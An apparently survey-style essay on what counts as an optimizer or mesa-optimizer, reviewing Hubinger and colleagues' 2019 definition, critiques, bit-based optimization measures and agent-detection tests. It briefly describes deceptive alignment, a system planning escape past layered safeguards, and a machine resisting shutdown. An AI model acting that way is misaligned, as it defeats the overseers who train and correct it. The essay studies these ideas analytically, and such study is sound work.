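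Even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective of a sort. If an objective gives 1 point for whatever the cap does and 0 for anything else, the cap scores perfectly everywhere, but we learn nothing about bottle caps from this. Hubinger and colleagues expect the behavioural objective of a mesa-optimizer to be more informative, because a mesa-optimizer selects its outputs using its mesa-objective. They concede in a footnote that this assumes search is enough to produce coherent objectives, and that they do not know whether it is necessary or sufficient.

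### When training might produce a mesa-optimizer

Hubinger and colleagues did not think any system in 2019 was a dangerous mesa-optimizer, but they gave theoretical reasons why later systems might be. A few simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a system can be trained to do so without learning to search. Chess has far too many positions for a few simple rules to be enough, and the best chess programs of the time used a search that engineers had written by hand.

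They illustrate the general idea with a toy model, in which they measure optimization in bits. Each bit halves the set of options still in play. Suppose that a system will face $N$ kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy, and that training can supply $P$ bits in total. Building a model that can do $x$ bits of search whenever it runs costs $f(x)$ of them. Training spreads the rest over the $N$ situations, so each one gets

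$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

The paper doesn't specify $f$. Suppose $f(x)=x^2$ and $P=10{,}000$. With 10 situations, the best amount of search is 5 bits, for a total of 1,002.5 bits per situation, compared with 1,000 without search. With 100 situations, the best amount is 50 bits, which raises the total from 100 to 125. With 200 situations, the best choice is to spend the whole training budget on search, which raises the total from 50 to 100. Search therefore adds little when the environment is uniform, but becomes valuable as the environment grows more varied.

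Hubinger and colleagues say that the model rests on questionable simplifications. The most doubtful is probably the assumption that the situations have nothing in common. If a habit learned in one situation also works in most of the others, each bit that training uses on habits achieves much more, and the case for search is weaker.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" argues that training tends to favour simple models, and that a search can be a short way to write down complicated behaviour. A list of every turn in a long maze takes up more room than a general method for solving mazes, so training might produce the general method even if it only ever used one maze. Memory should also make a learned search more likely, since a model that can store intermediate results has more time to search.

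Other considerations make training less likely to produce a search. A search takes time to run, so training that penalises slow models will favour heuristics that don't need one. Gradient descent also has to build the search in small steps, nearly all of which improve the score, and a half-built search routine may not improve it at all.

### How the two objectives can come apart

Suppose engineers train an agent in mazes where every door is red and nothing else is, and reward it for reaching a door. An agent that searches for routes to red things would get the same rewards as one that searches for routes to doors. If the doors are later blue and other things are red, the agent that searches for red things may navigate just as skilfully to the wrong place. Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not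 everywhere, and robustly aligned if the two agree across environments.

Several of their examples involve cleaning robots. One robot's mesa-objective is the number of times it has swept a dusty floor. It cleans well until it can scatter the dust and sweep again. Another tries to collect as much dust as possible in its vacuum cleaner. It also cleans well, until it finds a potted plant and vacuums up the soil. Both robots have learned a proxy, an objective that was correlated with clean floors during training.

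A stranger robot has the objective of reducing the total amount of stuff in existence. It cleans the room because it mistakenly believes that the dirt it picks up is destroyed. The room need not change at all for this robot to go wrong, because it will stop cleaning once its knowledge of physics improves. The mesa-objective may also be a slightly inaccurate copy of a base objective that is too complicated for the network to represent. (The paper discusses at length a model that does well in training only so that training will leave its objective alone, which it calls deceptive alignment.)

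Hubinger and colleagues think proxies are likely because they save work. If humans cared only about spreading their genes, a child would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. Disliking pain is much quicker. Such a proxy works as long as it stays correlated with the base objective.

### What the definition holds fixed

The agent that looks for red things takes a different route in each maze because the best plan changes, but it still scores plans by whether they lead to something red. The definition therefore doesn't require a fixed environment or a fixed optimum, so it is compatible with the ecologists' point that a changing world has no single best design. Hubinger and colleagues expect mesa-optimizers to be most likely in varied environments.

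The definition requires an objective inside the system for the search to use, but that objective doesn't have to last for any particular length of time. A system that searched for red things on Mondays and blue things on Tuesdays would be an optimizer on both days, with a different mesa-objective on each. Hubinger and colleagues expect a mesa-optimizer to keep serving its mesa-objective after a distribution shift, because it calculates its behaviour from that objective. But a system can meet the definition even if this prediction is wrong.

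### Whether humans and evolution qualify

Hubinger and colleagues use humans as their main example of mesa-optimizers, with evolution as the base optimizer. Critics have argued that neither meets the definition.

Matthew Barnett (2019) argues in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* that the definition excludes humans. He says that people usually consider three or four options at most when deciding, after habits and rules of thumb have done most of the selecting. He sees little reason to think that the brain compares even those few options using an explicit objective function. He also describes a small network that has learned to head for the nearest key in a game. It looks as if it is searching for ways to get more keys, but it may only be following a rule such as "walk along the wall until a key is in sight".

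Barnett worries that if researchers expect every dangerous model to contain an explicit objective, they may rely on finding and reading it, which will not work on a model that has none. He prefers the term "malign generalization", which applies when a trained system does something in use that is so bad that its makers would have preferred it to fail completely, regardless of how the system works.

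One commenter replied with the example of a prisoner who spends 23 hours a day reading, exercising and chatting, and one hour planning an escape. This prisoner lives much like an ordinary one who would leave only if someone left a door open. If the prison has five layers of security and each is 90% reliable, it will hold the ordinary prisoner with 99.999% certainty, but the planner will look for a way to make all five fail together. The commenter argued that the safety concern applies as long as a noticeable part of a system's behaviour is explicit optimization.

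This is a good answer to the claim that humans rarely optimize, since an hour of planning a day can be enough. But it does not show that the planner's brain contains an explicit objective function, which is the part of the definition Barnett doubts most.

One of the paper's co-authors also replied. He was happy to drop the claim that "optimizer" is a good description of such agents, but wanted to keep the claim that a system's own goals can differ from the reward it was trained on. He wished there were a term for this that did not also imply optimization.

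In *There are meaningful distinctions between evolution and other processes*, Fowler argues that evolution fails the definition too, because nothing in nature contains a representation of fitness the way an engineer's computer stores the loss function. Fowler adds that evolution can go in circles, like the toxin-making bacteria, as in side-blotched lizards, whose throat colours follow a repeating cycle. Fowler compares this to a ball in a theme park's "lazy river", where underwater fans push the water around a loop. The ball drifts round for ever, so no ranking of the points by height could explain its path.

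### An objective that appears nowhere in the program

Fowler's respondent asked why it should matter whether the objective is explicit. Suppose two machines train the same language model, one by calculating the loss at each step and the other with hardware that makes exactly the same changes to the weights without ever calculating the loss. Both will produce the same model, for the same reason.

Fowler guessed that hardware of this kind would be wildly inefficient, like a gigantic table of answers worked out in advance. The respondent then gave an example that is only one line long:

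$$y \leftarrow y\left(1.5-\frac{x\,y^2}{2}\right)$$

This line is one step of Newton's method for finding $1/\sqrt{x}$. Repeating it from a reasonable starting guess minimises $|x-1/y^2|$, but the line contains neither this expression nor its value.

For instance, let $x=4$, so the answer is 0.5, and start with a guess of $y=0.4$. The bracket comes to $1.5-4\times0.16/2=1.18$, and the new guess is $0.4\times1.18=0.472$. The quantity $|4-1/y^2|$ drops from 2.25 to about 0.49. Two more steps reduce it to 0.04 and then 0.0003.

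The line also works when the optimum changes. If $x$ changes to 9 when $y$ is at 0.5, the next step overshoots to about 0.19, but after five steps $y$ is within 0.0001 of the new optimum of one third. So in a clear sense the program is optimizing something, and it keeps doing so when the problem changes, although it fails the "explicitly represented" clause.

It is less clear which objective the system has. The square of $|x-1/y^2|$ is smallest at the same values of $y$ as $|x-1/y^2|$ itself, and so is $|y-1/\sqrt{x}|$ if $y$ is positive. The line of code is equally good evidence for all three. An inspector could use it to find the best $y$ for any $x$, but not to tell how bad each wrong answer is.

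### Why the clause is there

The respondent later suggested that the clause requires an explicit objective because everything would be an optimizer if people could invent any objective after the event. For any trained model, one can define a function that equals 1 for exactly that model and 0 for every other, which makes the model the best possible one on that function. The same trick works for a rock, and it gives a bottle cap its empty behavioural objective.

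The respondent proposed instead that someone should be able to deduce the objective fairly easily by inspecting how the process works, without running the whole process. Newton's method passes this test because the guess stops changing when the bracket equals 1, which happens when $xy^2=1$. The objective invented for the rock fails because nobody could state it without first knowing what the rock does.

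This is an improvement, but it makes the answer depend on who is inspecting. A mathematician can read an objective off one line of code, but nobody can yet do this for most of what happens in a large network. The same model might fail the test this year and pass it in five years because inspection tools have improved.

The respondent also asked whether Fowler would call AlphaZero's training an optimizer. AlphaZero is a program that learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself, so the best way to play kept changing as its opponent improved. If its objective is still always checkmate, then by the same reasoning evolution's objective is always inclusive fitness.

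Fowler became much less confident in the argument after this. AlphaZero's training surely counts as optimization on any reasonable definition, and Fowler saw no fundamental reason why similar training on a variant of the game couldn't get stuck in a loop. If so, a process can go in circles and still be an optimizer. Another commenter noted that this happens in practice with a pair of networks in which one makes fake images and the other is trained to spot them. The first network finds an image that fools the second, the second memorises it, and the first moves on to other images until it returns to the one it started with.

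Fowler still distinguished chess computers from evolution because a programmer can find and change the rules for checkmate stored in the computer, while in nature one can alter only the surroundings. This difference matters to anyone who hopes to correct a system by editing its objective, but it is a poor reason to say that evolution does not optimize. Fowler ended up fairly confident that the "explicit internal representation" part of the definition needs changing.

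### Selection and control

Abram Demski objects that the definition covers only half of what people mean by optimization. In *Selection vs Control*, written in response to the paper, he separates selection from control. A selection process, such as a search for good network weights, can try many candidates and get feedback on each, and only the last one has to be right. A controller, such as a heat-seeking missile, gets one attempt, and each move it makes affects which moves are available later.

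Demski arranges some familiar objects by how much they resemble agents. A bottle cap has no sensors and no way to act. A thermostat senses the temperature and corrects it. Plants, which he compares to very complicated thermostats, achieve difficult things in difficult surroundings with no apparent explicit target. A guided missile may have a simple model of where its target is, but it probably steers by formulas rather than search, so the 2019 definition would exclude it. A chess program is a controller because it gets only one attempt at each real game, but it chooses its moves by searching through thousands of imaginary games.

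Only the chess program is an optimizer under the definition, although Demski thinks things start to resemble agents somewhat earlier. He agrees that bottle caps are not a concern, but he thinks a model could be a powerful controller, and badly misaligned, without any internal search. Such a model probably would not betray its makers through a careful plan, but it could still do a lot of damage.

Selection and control also cope differently with change. Demski considers defining control as optimization that happens as events unfold, where every result counts and the system must handle a changing environment. He is not satisfied with this definition, because natural selection compares many candidates but also happens as events unfold. He wonders whether selection and control are two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system, and says he remains somewhat confused.

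According to a reply under his post, a search always takes place within some model of the world, even if that model is only implicit. If the model no longer matches reality after a distribution shift, the system can keep finding plans that are excellent according to the model but achieve nothing in the world. The 2019 definition would still count this system as an optimizer, but not a thermostat that kept a room at 20 degrees through an unusually cold winter.

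Search alone also doesn't make a system try to affect the world. *Two senses of "optimizer"*, by another co-author of the paper, compares a computer that solves very large linear programs (a standard type of optimization problem) with one that solves them and also tries to stop people from switching it off. Both computers search, and the first may be better at the mathematics, but only the second is optimizing anything about its own state.

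### From a clean search to a mixture of habits

*Clarifying mesa-optimization*, a post from a winter 2022 research training programme, makes the opposite complaint, that the definition includes too much. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, have a component called attention, which scans many parts of the input and gives more weight to some of them. One could call that a search with an objective. The post says that attention might technically meet the definition, but that thinking of transformers this way is unhelpful.

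The post instead suggests picturing a chess grandmaster who has one second to move. With no time to work through many lines of play, the grandmaster relies on instincts shaped by years of slower analysis. These instincts approximate the results of a search without carrying one out. The post predicts that trained networks will be similar, with habits and fragments of search mixed throughout and no separate "optimizer" part for researchers to find.

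The post's main reason is that a network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can do each time it processes an input. To run a search, it would have to store a copy of the search routine in layer after layer, taking up space it could use for better heuristics. The post also notes that AlphaGo Zero, a Go program, still played very well with its hand-written search switched off, though it says this leaves open whether the network was simulating moves internally.

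If this picture is right, models will gradually do more optimization, so the post proposes asking whether a model can make long-term plans that might lead to catastrophe, rather than whether it is a mesa-optimizer. The post also makes testable predictions. For example, a network trained on small packing puzzles should not rediscover the standard step-by-step methods for solving them, and a language model should use different internal mechanisms for chess and Go. One commenter responded with studies suggesting that transformers do something like gradient descent when they learn from examples in a prompt.

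The argument about layers applies to a single pass through the network. A language model that writes out its reasoning runs many passes and can read what it wrote earlier, so it can repeat a step as often as it needs to. The post accounts for this in its scale of worrying systems, which puts models that think step by step at the lower end and models that also have a memory to plan with in the middle.

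### How writers use the term now

By 2026, engineers were building such systems. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) describes language models that companies deploy with planning modules, lasting memory and access to tools. It lists mesa-optimization as one of two ways models could develop their own goals. The other is goal misgeneralization, where a model behaves competently in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. Barnett's key-seeking network would count as goal misgeneralization whether or not it searches.

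Pierucci and colleagues keep internal search in their account of mesa-optimizers: training can produce a procedure that ranks actions by criteria that happened to work in training. But they describe mesa-optimizers as pursuing objectives that diverge from the training goal, as if divergence were part of the definition. In the 2019 paper, a mesa-optimizer could also be robustly aligned, and divergence was something to test for. Pierucci and colleagues also say that pressures such as varied tasks and a preference for compact models make mesa-optimization likely in capable systems. They cite the 2019 paper for this, but Hubinger and colleagues called their own work there speculative.

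An undated research page by EleutherAI, an AI research group, uses the word more loosely, applying it to any product of an optimization process that has the machinery "to carry out optimization or to exhibit agency". Because the machinery to exhibit agency is enough, one of Demski's controllers could qualify without searching.

The difference affects what counts as evidence. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments in which larger language models made more consistent choices and researchers could recover the models' preferences from their internal activity with simple statistical tools. If those results hold up, they are some evidence that the models represent an objective, but not that they search for outputs that score well on it, which the 2019 definition also requires.

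## Can an optimizer be recognised by its effects on the world?

Hubinger and colleagues' definition depends on what happens inside a system, which is hard to observe in a large network. Other writers define optimization by its results. Roughly, a system is optimizing if it keeps bringing about states of the world that would otherwise be rare, whatever its mechanism. Such a definition doesn't require reading a network's weights, and it can cover a tree as easily as a chess program. But it needs a baseline for what would have happened without the system, and that baseline may change with the environment.

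### Optimization power in bits

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed scoring an outcome by how unlikely it would be to do as well without optimization. The measure needs a ranking of the possible outcomes and a baseline $p$, which gives each outcome's probability if no optimization takes place. The optimization power of an outcome $x$ is then

$$\mathrm{OP}(x)=-\log_2 \Pr_{y\sim p}[\,y\succeq x\,]$$

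where $y\succeq x$ means that $y$ ranks at least as high as $x$. Each extra bit halves the baseline chance of doing as well.

For example, a panel of ten on-off switches has 1,024 settings. Its owner wants eight of the switches in particular positions and doesn't care about the other two, so four settings are equally good and the rest are equally bad. If every setting is equally likely by default, a robot that produces a good one scores $-\log_2(4/1024)=8$ bits.

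Now suppose an electrician fits a timer which, if left alone, produces a good setting on a quarter of evenings. The robot makes the same movements and gets the same result, but it scores only $-\log_2(1/4)=2$ bits, because the baseline has changed even though the owner's ranking hasn't. Two scores are comparable only if they use the same ranking and baseline.

Altair (2023), in *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, extends the measure to changes over time. On this account, optimization is movement up a ranking of states, and its amount is the later state's score minus the earlier state's. With eight equally likely states in strict order, moving from the fourth best (1 bit) to the second best (2 bits) is one bit of optimization. A state that stays the same should gain nothing, but this holds only if both scores use the same baseline, and Altair notes that the baseline may itself change with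 time. If the panel is already in a good setting while the electrician works, and the observer updates the baseline, the panel's score falls by 6 bits even though no switch has moved.

Yudkowsky also treats a high score as evidence that an optimizer is at work. One commenter replied that this depends on what an optimizer would have done. If any optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, a result of 10 bits is evidence that no optimizer is present, even though that result would occur by chance only about once in a thousand tries.

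### Flint's optimizing systems

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from any of a large set of starting states (the basin of attraction) into a much smaller target set, even when something disturbs it on the way. The system includes both the thing doing the optimizing, if there is one, and the thing it acts on.

Judged by its effects, a ball in a bowl qualifies as an optimizer because it comes to rest at the bottom from any starting point inside the bowl, and a nudge only delays it. A bouncing billiard ball does not qualify, because a nudge changes where it stops. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it doesn't qualify either, because the target set (water inside) is no smaller than the set of starting states, and a drop that gets out doesn't go back.

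The basin always has an edge, and Flint says that a system pushed over it "dies". The one-line program for $1/\sqrt{x}$, which did not meet Hubinger and colleagues' definition, is an optimizing system in Flint's sense. With $x=4$, if someone overwrites the program's current guess with 0.8, it still settles at 0.5. If they overwrite it with 1.2, the next guesses are about −1.7, 6.6 and −565, and the program never recovers.

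A change in the weather can stop a house with a working thermostat from reaching its target temperature. Suppose the thermostat is set to 20°C and the heater can keep the house at most 30 degrees warmer than the air outside. If the air outside is between −10°C and 20°C, the house returns to 20°C after someone opens a window. At −20°C outside, the house settles at 10°C. The thermostat and heater work exactly as before, but Flint's system includes the weather, so the house is no longer an optimizing system with a target of 20°C.

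One could say the house now has a target of 10 degrees, since it cools or warms to 10 from any starting temperature. An unheated house likewise settles at the outdoor temperature. A heated house is more of an optimizing system because it reaches the same temperature in many kinds of weather. Flint calls this robustness and treats it as a matter of degree, which depends on how many aspects of the system one can disturb, and by how much, without changing where it ends up.

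### Whether a frozen model qualifies

According to Flint, a network that identifies faces in a single pass is not an optimizing system. It turns a photograph into an answer and stops. If a fault corrupts the calculation halfway through, nothing corrects the error.

The training that produced the network may qualify, however. In the earlier example of a model that can output only one number, gradient descent brings the number to the mean of the data from any starting point. It also corrects the number if someone overwrites it during training, but not if someone overwrites it after training ends.

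A model with frozen weights can still be part of an optimizing system if the results of its actions feed back into it. For example, a language model might edit a program, run tests, read the errors and try again until the tests pass. If it can repair many different broken versions, and deleting a line while it works only delays it, then the model, the program and the tests together fit the definition. They stop fitting it if somebody removes the tests or switches to a programming language the model can't write, even though the weights haven't changed.

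The target set must stay the same, but the optimum can move. Suppose gradient descent fits a prediction to the mean of some data, and that mean moves from 2 to 5. "The prediction equals 2" is then no longer the target, but "the prediction equals the mean of the current data" describes the target before and after the move, provided that the data count as part of the system. So whether a system keeps its target can depend on how the observer describes the target. The system also needs a lasting source of power, and Flint suggests either assuming an outside supply or applying the definition only up to a stated time.

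A critical reviewer, commenting under Flint's essay, says that dynamical systems theory already calls what Flint describes an attractor, as Flint acknowledges. The reviewer mainly objects that the definition leaves out learning. An agent can steer any world in a whole class without knowing in advance which one it is in, while the ball reaches the bottom only in its own bowl. A theory of "optimization risks" that ignored this difference would have to include pandemics and runaway global warming along with AI.

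Flint could count the shape of the bowl as part of the starting state. A system that finds the bottom of many differently shaped bowls would then have a wider basin. This would describe what a learning system achieves, but would not distinguish learning from other causes of a wide basin, such as a very strong motor.

### Optimizing systems in the Game of Life

Krakovna and Kumar (2021), in *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, made Flint's ideas more exact by applying them to a very simple world. The Game of Life is an endless grid of cells, each alive or dead, and a fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its neighbours. Krakovna and Kumar represent a possible agent as a finite pattern of live cells and its environment as a pattern around it, which they call a context. A pattern is robust for some property within a set of contexts if the grid eventually reaches a state with that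 property whenever the pattern is placed in any of those contexts.

The main example is the "eater", a pattern that absorbs gliders, which are small patterns that travel across the grid. If the context contains only gliders heading for the eater, the grid always ends up empty apart from the eater. The definition fixes the rule, the property and the set of contexts, so it doesn't cover how the eater will fare in a context outside that set.

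A pattern looks more like an optimizer when the set of contexts is larger or the property is more restrictive, but Krakovna and Kumar found no clearly correct way to measure the size of either. They also initially counted the empty grid as an optimizing system, because small groups of stray cells die out on it. They withdrew the example after realising that stray cells also die out in the empty space around any other finite pattern, so every finite pattern would qualify.

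They also suggest that robustness may conflict with what Flint calls retargetability, the property that a small change can give a system a different target. A general-purpose computer built out of live cells will compute something else if it gets a new input, so any context that interferes with its input knocks it off its original target. Similarly, if a language model takes instructions from its prompt, text that gets there by accident or from an attacker may redirect it.

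### Can there be a good measure of optimization?

Yudkowsky's measure uses only the order of outcomes and ignores how much better one is than another. In *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel looked for a measure based on a utility function $u$, which gives each outcome a number. They hoped it would apply across many settings, as Claude Shannon's measure of information does. Their first attempt divided up the baseline's expected utility, counting from the worst outcome, but adding a terrible outcome that could never happen reduced every score to almost nothing.

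In a follow-up, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023), in *Optimisation measures*, listed what a good measure should do. It compares the baseline $p$ with $p_a$, the probabilities of the outcomes after an action $a$. They set six formal requirements:

1. Small changes in $p$, $p_a$ or $u$ make only small changes to the score.
2. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number doesn't change it.
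3. Adding the same number to every utility doesn't change it.
4. An action that leaves expected utility where it was scores zero.
5. An action with higher expected utility scores higher.
6. Choosing at random between two actions scores the matching average of their scores.

Their seventh requirement was informal: the measure should be "interesting and not weird", and in particular it shouldn't just repeat expected utility.

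They proved that a measure meets the first six requirements only if it is the expected value of the utility function itself, shifted so that the baseline scores zero and rescaled in some continuous way. A simple case is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{p_a}[u]-\mathbb{E}_{p}[u]}{u(x_1)-u(x_2)}$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two fixed outcomes that set the scale. This is an impossibility result only if every such measure fails the seventh requirement. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel think that it probably does, but they leave open that a subtler choice of scale might produce something interesting.

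Yudkowsky's measure fails several of the six criteria. If three outcomes with utilities 0, 3 and 4 are equally likely by default, an action that guarantees the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and scores $\log_2(3/2)\approx0.58$ bits. An action with an even chance of the best and the worst outcomes has an expected utility of only 2 but scores $\tfrac12\log_2 3\approx0.79$ bits. The measure rewards hitting a rare outcome, even when trying for it lowers the optimizer's expected utility.

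Scott Garrabrant suggested giving up the sixth requirement. His measure is the smallest change to the baseline probabilities that would give an expected utility as good as the action's. The change is measured by KL divergence, a standard way to compare distributions, and losses are treated separately. If the robot succeeds 90% of the time, it scores about 3.3 bits without the timer and 1.7 with it. His measure meets the other five formal requirements, but it still depends on the baseline.

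A commenter doubted the fourth and fifth requirements because getting away with an armed robbery may take more skill than getting a menial job, even if the robbery brings in less money. One reply was that we may want to give credit only for useful optimization. The two sides may therefore be trying to measure different things.

Altair thinks the search went wrong by starting from utilities. An agent needs utilities to choose between gambles, such as a 70% chance of the second-best outcome and a 60% chance of the best, but gradient descent and natural selection need only a direction. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) objects that a ranking alone is quite limiting because it gives no way to average over a series of states. One has to compare series by their worst state, their median or something similar. Altair's bits avoid this problem, but only by bringing back a probability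 distribution.

The latest definition takes all of these ingredients as given. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, define an optimizer as a mathematical rule with three inputs: an amount of optimizing power $k$, a value function $g$ and a starting distribution $p$. The rule returns a new distribution over states of the world. With no power, it returns $p$ unchanged. As $k$ rises, the expected value of $g$ never falls, and in the limit almost all the probability lies on states with values near the highest possible. One example is the Boltzmann optimizer, which gives each state $x$ the probability

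$$\frac{p(x)\,e^{k g(x)}}{\sum_y p(y)\,e^{k g(y)}}$$

On the switch panel, let $g$ be 1 for a good setting and 0 for a bad one. With $k=5$, the chance of a good setting rises from 1 in 256 to about 37%. Once the timer has raised the starting chance to a quarter, the same $k$ gives 98%. Yudkowsky's measure gave the same result a lower score after the timer was added, whereas here the same power $k$ gives a better result. This approach is useful for proving theorems about optimizers, which was the paper's purpose, but it gives no way to find $k$, $g$ or $p$ in an actual machine.

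### Choosing the baseline

The more someone knows about how a machine works, the less its results surprise them, but a commenter under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* objected that this knowledge should not make the results any less optimized. The reply was that the baseline should be what the observer would expect if there were no optimizer, whatever the observer actually believes. The commenter answered, "if you know everything, then nothing ever will be an optimizer!" The next reply was that Yudkowsky's measure only shows how much optimization is happening, much as length shows how much of an object there is, and does not define optimization.

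It is also harder than it sounds to work out what to expect without the optimizer. *Meaning and Agency* uses Yudkowsky's example of a friend driving him to the airport. He can't predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will arrive. Their arrival looks impressive compared with a baseline in which the friend turns at random. But to construct that baseline, Yudkowsky has to ignore the fact that his friend is trying to reach the airport while keeping everything else he knows about the city. He must therefore have already identified the friend as the agent. The essay concludes that the measure is better for checking a suspected optimizer than for finding one.

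The score can also depend more on the environment than on the optimizer. One commenter pointed out that it is easy to get a taco in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so the same person with the same tastes would score very differently in the two places. A separate baseline for each place would account for this, but the commenter thinks finding the right baseline is nearly the whole problem.

Altair accepts that there is often no single right baseline. Suppose that probes land on a foggy planet, roll a long way and end up in clusters. The clusters would surprise someone who expected flat ground but not someone who knew about the planet's craters, and both people would be measuring something real.

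The same is true of the robot's two scores. The 8-bit score measures how rare good settings are among all settings, and the 2-bit score measures how much the robot adds to a building that has a timer. The drop from 8 bits to 2 therefore doesn't show that the robot has become worse at its job. For a trained model in a new environment, a sensible baseline would be what happens there with the model switched off, as long as whoever reports the score states that baseline.

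### Drawing the boundary

Flint avoids separating the optimizer from its surroundings by considering only the whole system. Daniel Filan had asked whether a person's liver is an optimizer for making money, since the person would earn nothing without it. Flint answers that the person and the economy together form an optimizing system, and that asking which part does the optimizing makes no more sense than asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. A tree can't be divided into an optimizer and a thing being optimized either, though a robot moving a vase can be, fairly well.

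This is reasonable for trees, but someone deciding whether to deploy a model wants to know what the model contributes. Dovetail, the research group behind the definition by Cross and colleagues, calls the whole thing an "optimizing system" and uses "optimizer" only where it can attribute the optimization to a particular region.

In *Draft: The optimization toolbox* (2023), Altair suggests how to find the region of a system that is the optimizer: change one part at a time, run the system again and see which changes ruin the result. In the Game of Life, this would mean flipping cells. The method can mislead, because flipping some empty cells might create a pattern that flies in and destroys the optimizer, even though we would not call those cells part of it. For a coding model, deleting either the tests or the weights would ruin the result, so we would need another reason to call the model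 the optimizer and not the tests.

Flint's approach also lets the observer choose the system's outer boundary. A commenter under Krakovna and Kumar's post imagined two planets 20 light years from Earth falling towards each other. A system that included both the Earth and those planets would reliably reach a state in which the planets had crashed, whatever people did on Earth. It would count as an optimizing system, but we would learn nothing about the people from that.

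Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that such choices are unavoidable. On their account, whether something is an agent depends on a "reference frame": where we draw its boundary, which variables we treat as causes, what we count as meaningfully pursuing a goal and which changes in behaviour we count as adapting. In their example, the boundary of a learning program that runs on a neural network could go around the whole network, or around only its last few layers, with the earlier layers counted as part of the environment.

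*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that defining agency relative to a frame of reference, as Abel and colleagues do, makes it a property of someone's perspective and not of the system. The objection is too strong. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but two people who agree on the frame can measure a car's speed, and one of them can be wrong. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that they still lack a principle for choosing the frame. Until there is one, two careful people can disagree about whether a model is an agent without either being wrong.

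### Choosing the ranking

Anything can count as an optimizer if the observer is free to choose the ranking or target, as with the objective invented for the bottle cap, and Altair admits that measuring optimization in bits does not prevent this. Optimizers can also be hard to recognise when they lack ability. According to *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), if a creature is too limited to reach its goal, nobody can tell its search for cheese from random wandering.

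Even two sensible rankings of the outcomes can give opposite answers. Cross and colleagues describe a railway junction where an agent controls two sets of points, with four possible settings. People rank one setting last because it makes both trains turn and crash, but a badly trained agent ranks it first. If the four settings are equally likely by default and the agent always chooses the crash, it scores 2 bits of optimization by its own ranking and 0 by the human one, so an observer who used only the human ranking would see no optimization.

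Yudkowsky answers that attributing a goal to a system is justified only if it makes the full description of events shorter. Suppose it takes 20 bits to state that the robot exists and what its goal is. Without the timer, this saves 8 bits each evening in describing the panel, so the full description is shorter after three evenings. With the timer, it saves only 2 bits an evening, so this takes more than ten evenings. A goal that just lists what happened never shortens the description, because stating it takes as long as describing the events. Altair similarly proposes using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given description, as an objective test, and *Draft: Inferring minimizers* begins to work out the easiest cases.

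Even when describing a system by its goal is shorter, Yudkowsky doesn't think that is enough if an equally good description leaves goals out. If a coin always lands on heads, we can say so without saying that it wants to. The robot may fail this test too, since "the panel always ends up in one of these four settings" is just as short. Talking about a goal becomes useful when people jam switches, cut wires or move the panel, and the robot still produces the predicted result by getting round each obstacle in ways nobody foresaw.

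## Can an optimizer be recognised by how it responds to a changed environment?

Suppose someone rewires the switch panel so that every "on" becomes an "off". A robot that only repeats a memorised sequence of movements will produce the wrong setting every evening. A robot that works towards its owner's preferred settings should change its movements, if it can find out about the rewiring. Several definitions use this difference as a test. Most of them define an "agent", a system that chooses its actions for the sake of their consequences, which is close to an "optimizer".

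### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished several strategies for predicting what a thing will do. In the physical stance, we work from what it is made of and the laws of nature. In the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent and ask what it would do given its beliefs and desires. For example, we can predict many of a chess program's moves by assuming that it is trying to win, even if we know nothing about its code. Dennett thinks we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it.

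Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) discuss three of Dennett's examples in *Agents and Devices*. Newtonian physics explains why a falling stone follows a parabola, but "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the mechanical description "if it is too cold, start heating" is about as simple as the intentional description "keep the temperature near the setting". The third example is AlphaGo's policy network, which plays Go well even without searching through future moves. A mechanical description would be a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, but "it wants to win at Go" takes a few words. So the intentional stance can suit a network that Hubinger and colleagues would not count as an optimizer because it does no search.

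Some philosophers insist that thermostats only behave as if they were agents. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), part of a research programme on "as-if" agency, argues that thermostats are worth studying even if those philosophers are right.

### Goal-seekers and devices

Orseau and colleagues turn Dennett's idea into a calculation. An observer watches a system's actions and compares two families of explanation. A "device" follows a rule that maps each situation directly to an action. An "agent" has a goal, and usually takes one of the best actions for reaching it. If both families start out equally likely, the probability that the system is an agent is

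$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{actions})=\frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d}$$

where $M_g$ is the probability that the agent family gives to the observed actions, averaged over possible goals and error rates, and $M_d$ is the same for devices, averaged over possible rules.

The test used a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An agent's possible goals were the four balloons, while a device could react only to its last move and whatever was directly in front of it. When the system ran in circles for 25 steps, the calculated probability that it was an agent was about four in a billion. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, its moves were about 940 times as likely under the agent family as under the device family. A system that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, was still classified as an agent.

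In another run, the system headed for one balloon, turned away before reaching it and went to a different one. When the agent family allowed only one goal per run, the test strongly favoured the device explanation, because the route was a poor way to reach any single balloon. When Orseau and colleagues allowed occasional changes of goal, the test favoured the agent explanation by an even larger margin. The test can therefore work when the goal changes, but the observer has to allow for changes in advance.

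Orseau and colleagues say that the result depends on the observer's background knowledge. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) goes further and questions whether anyone can separate agents from non-agents this way, since we can generally interpret one system as many different agents. The results on the grid were clear partly because the experimenters had limited the goals to four and the devices to simple reactions.

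### Swapping the effects of two actions

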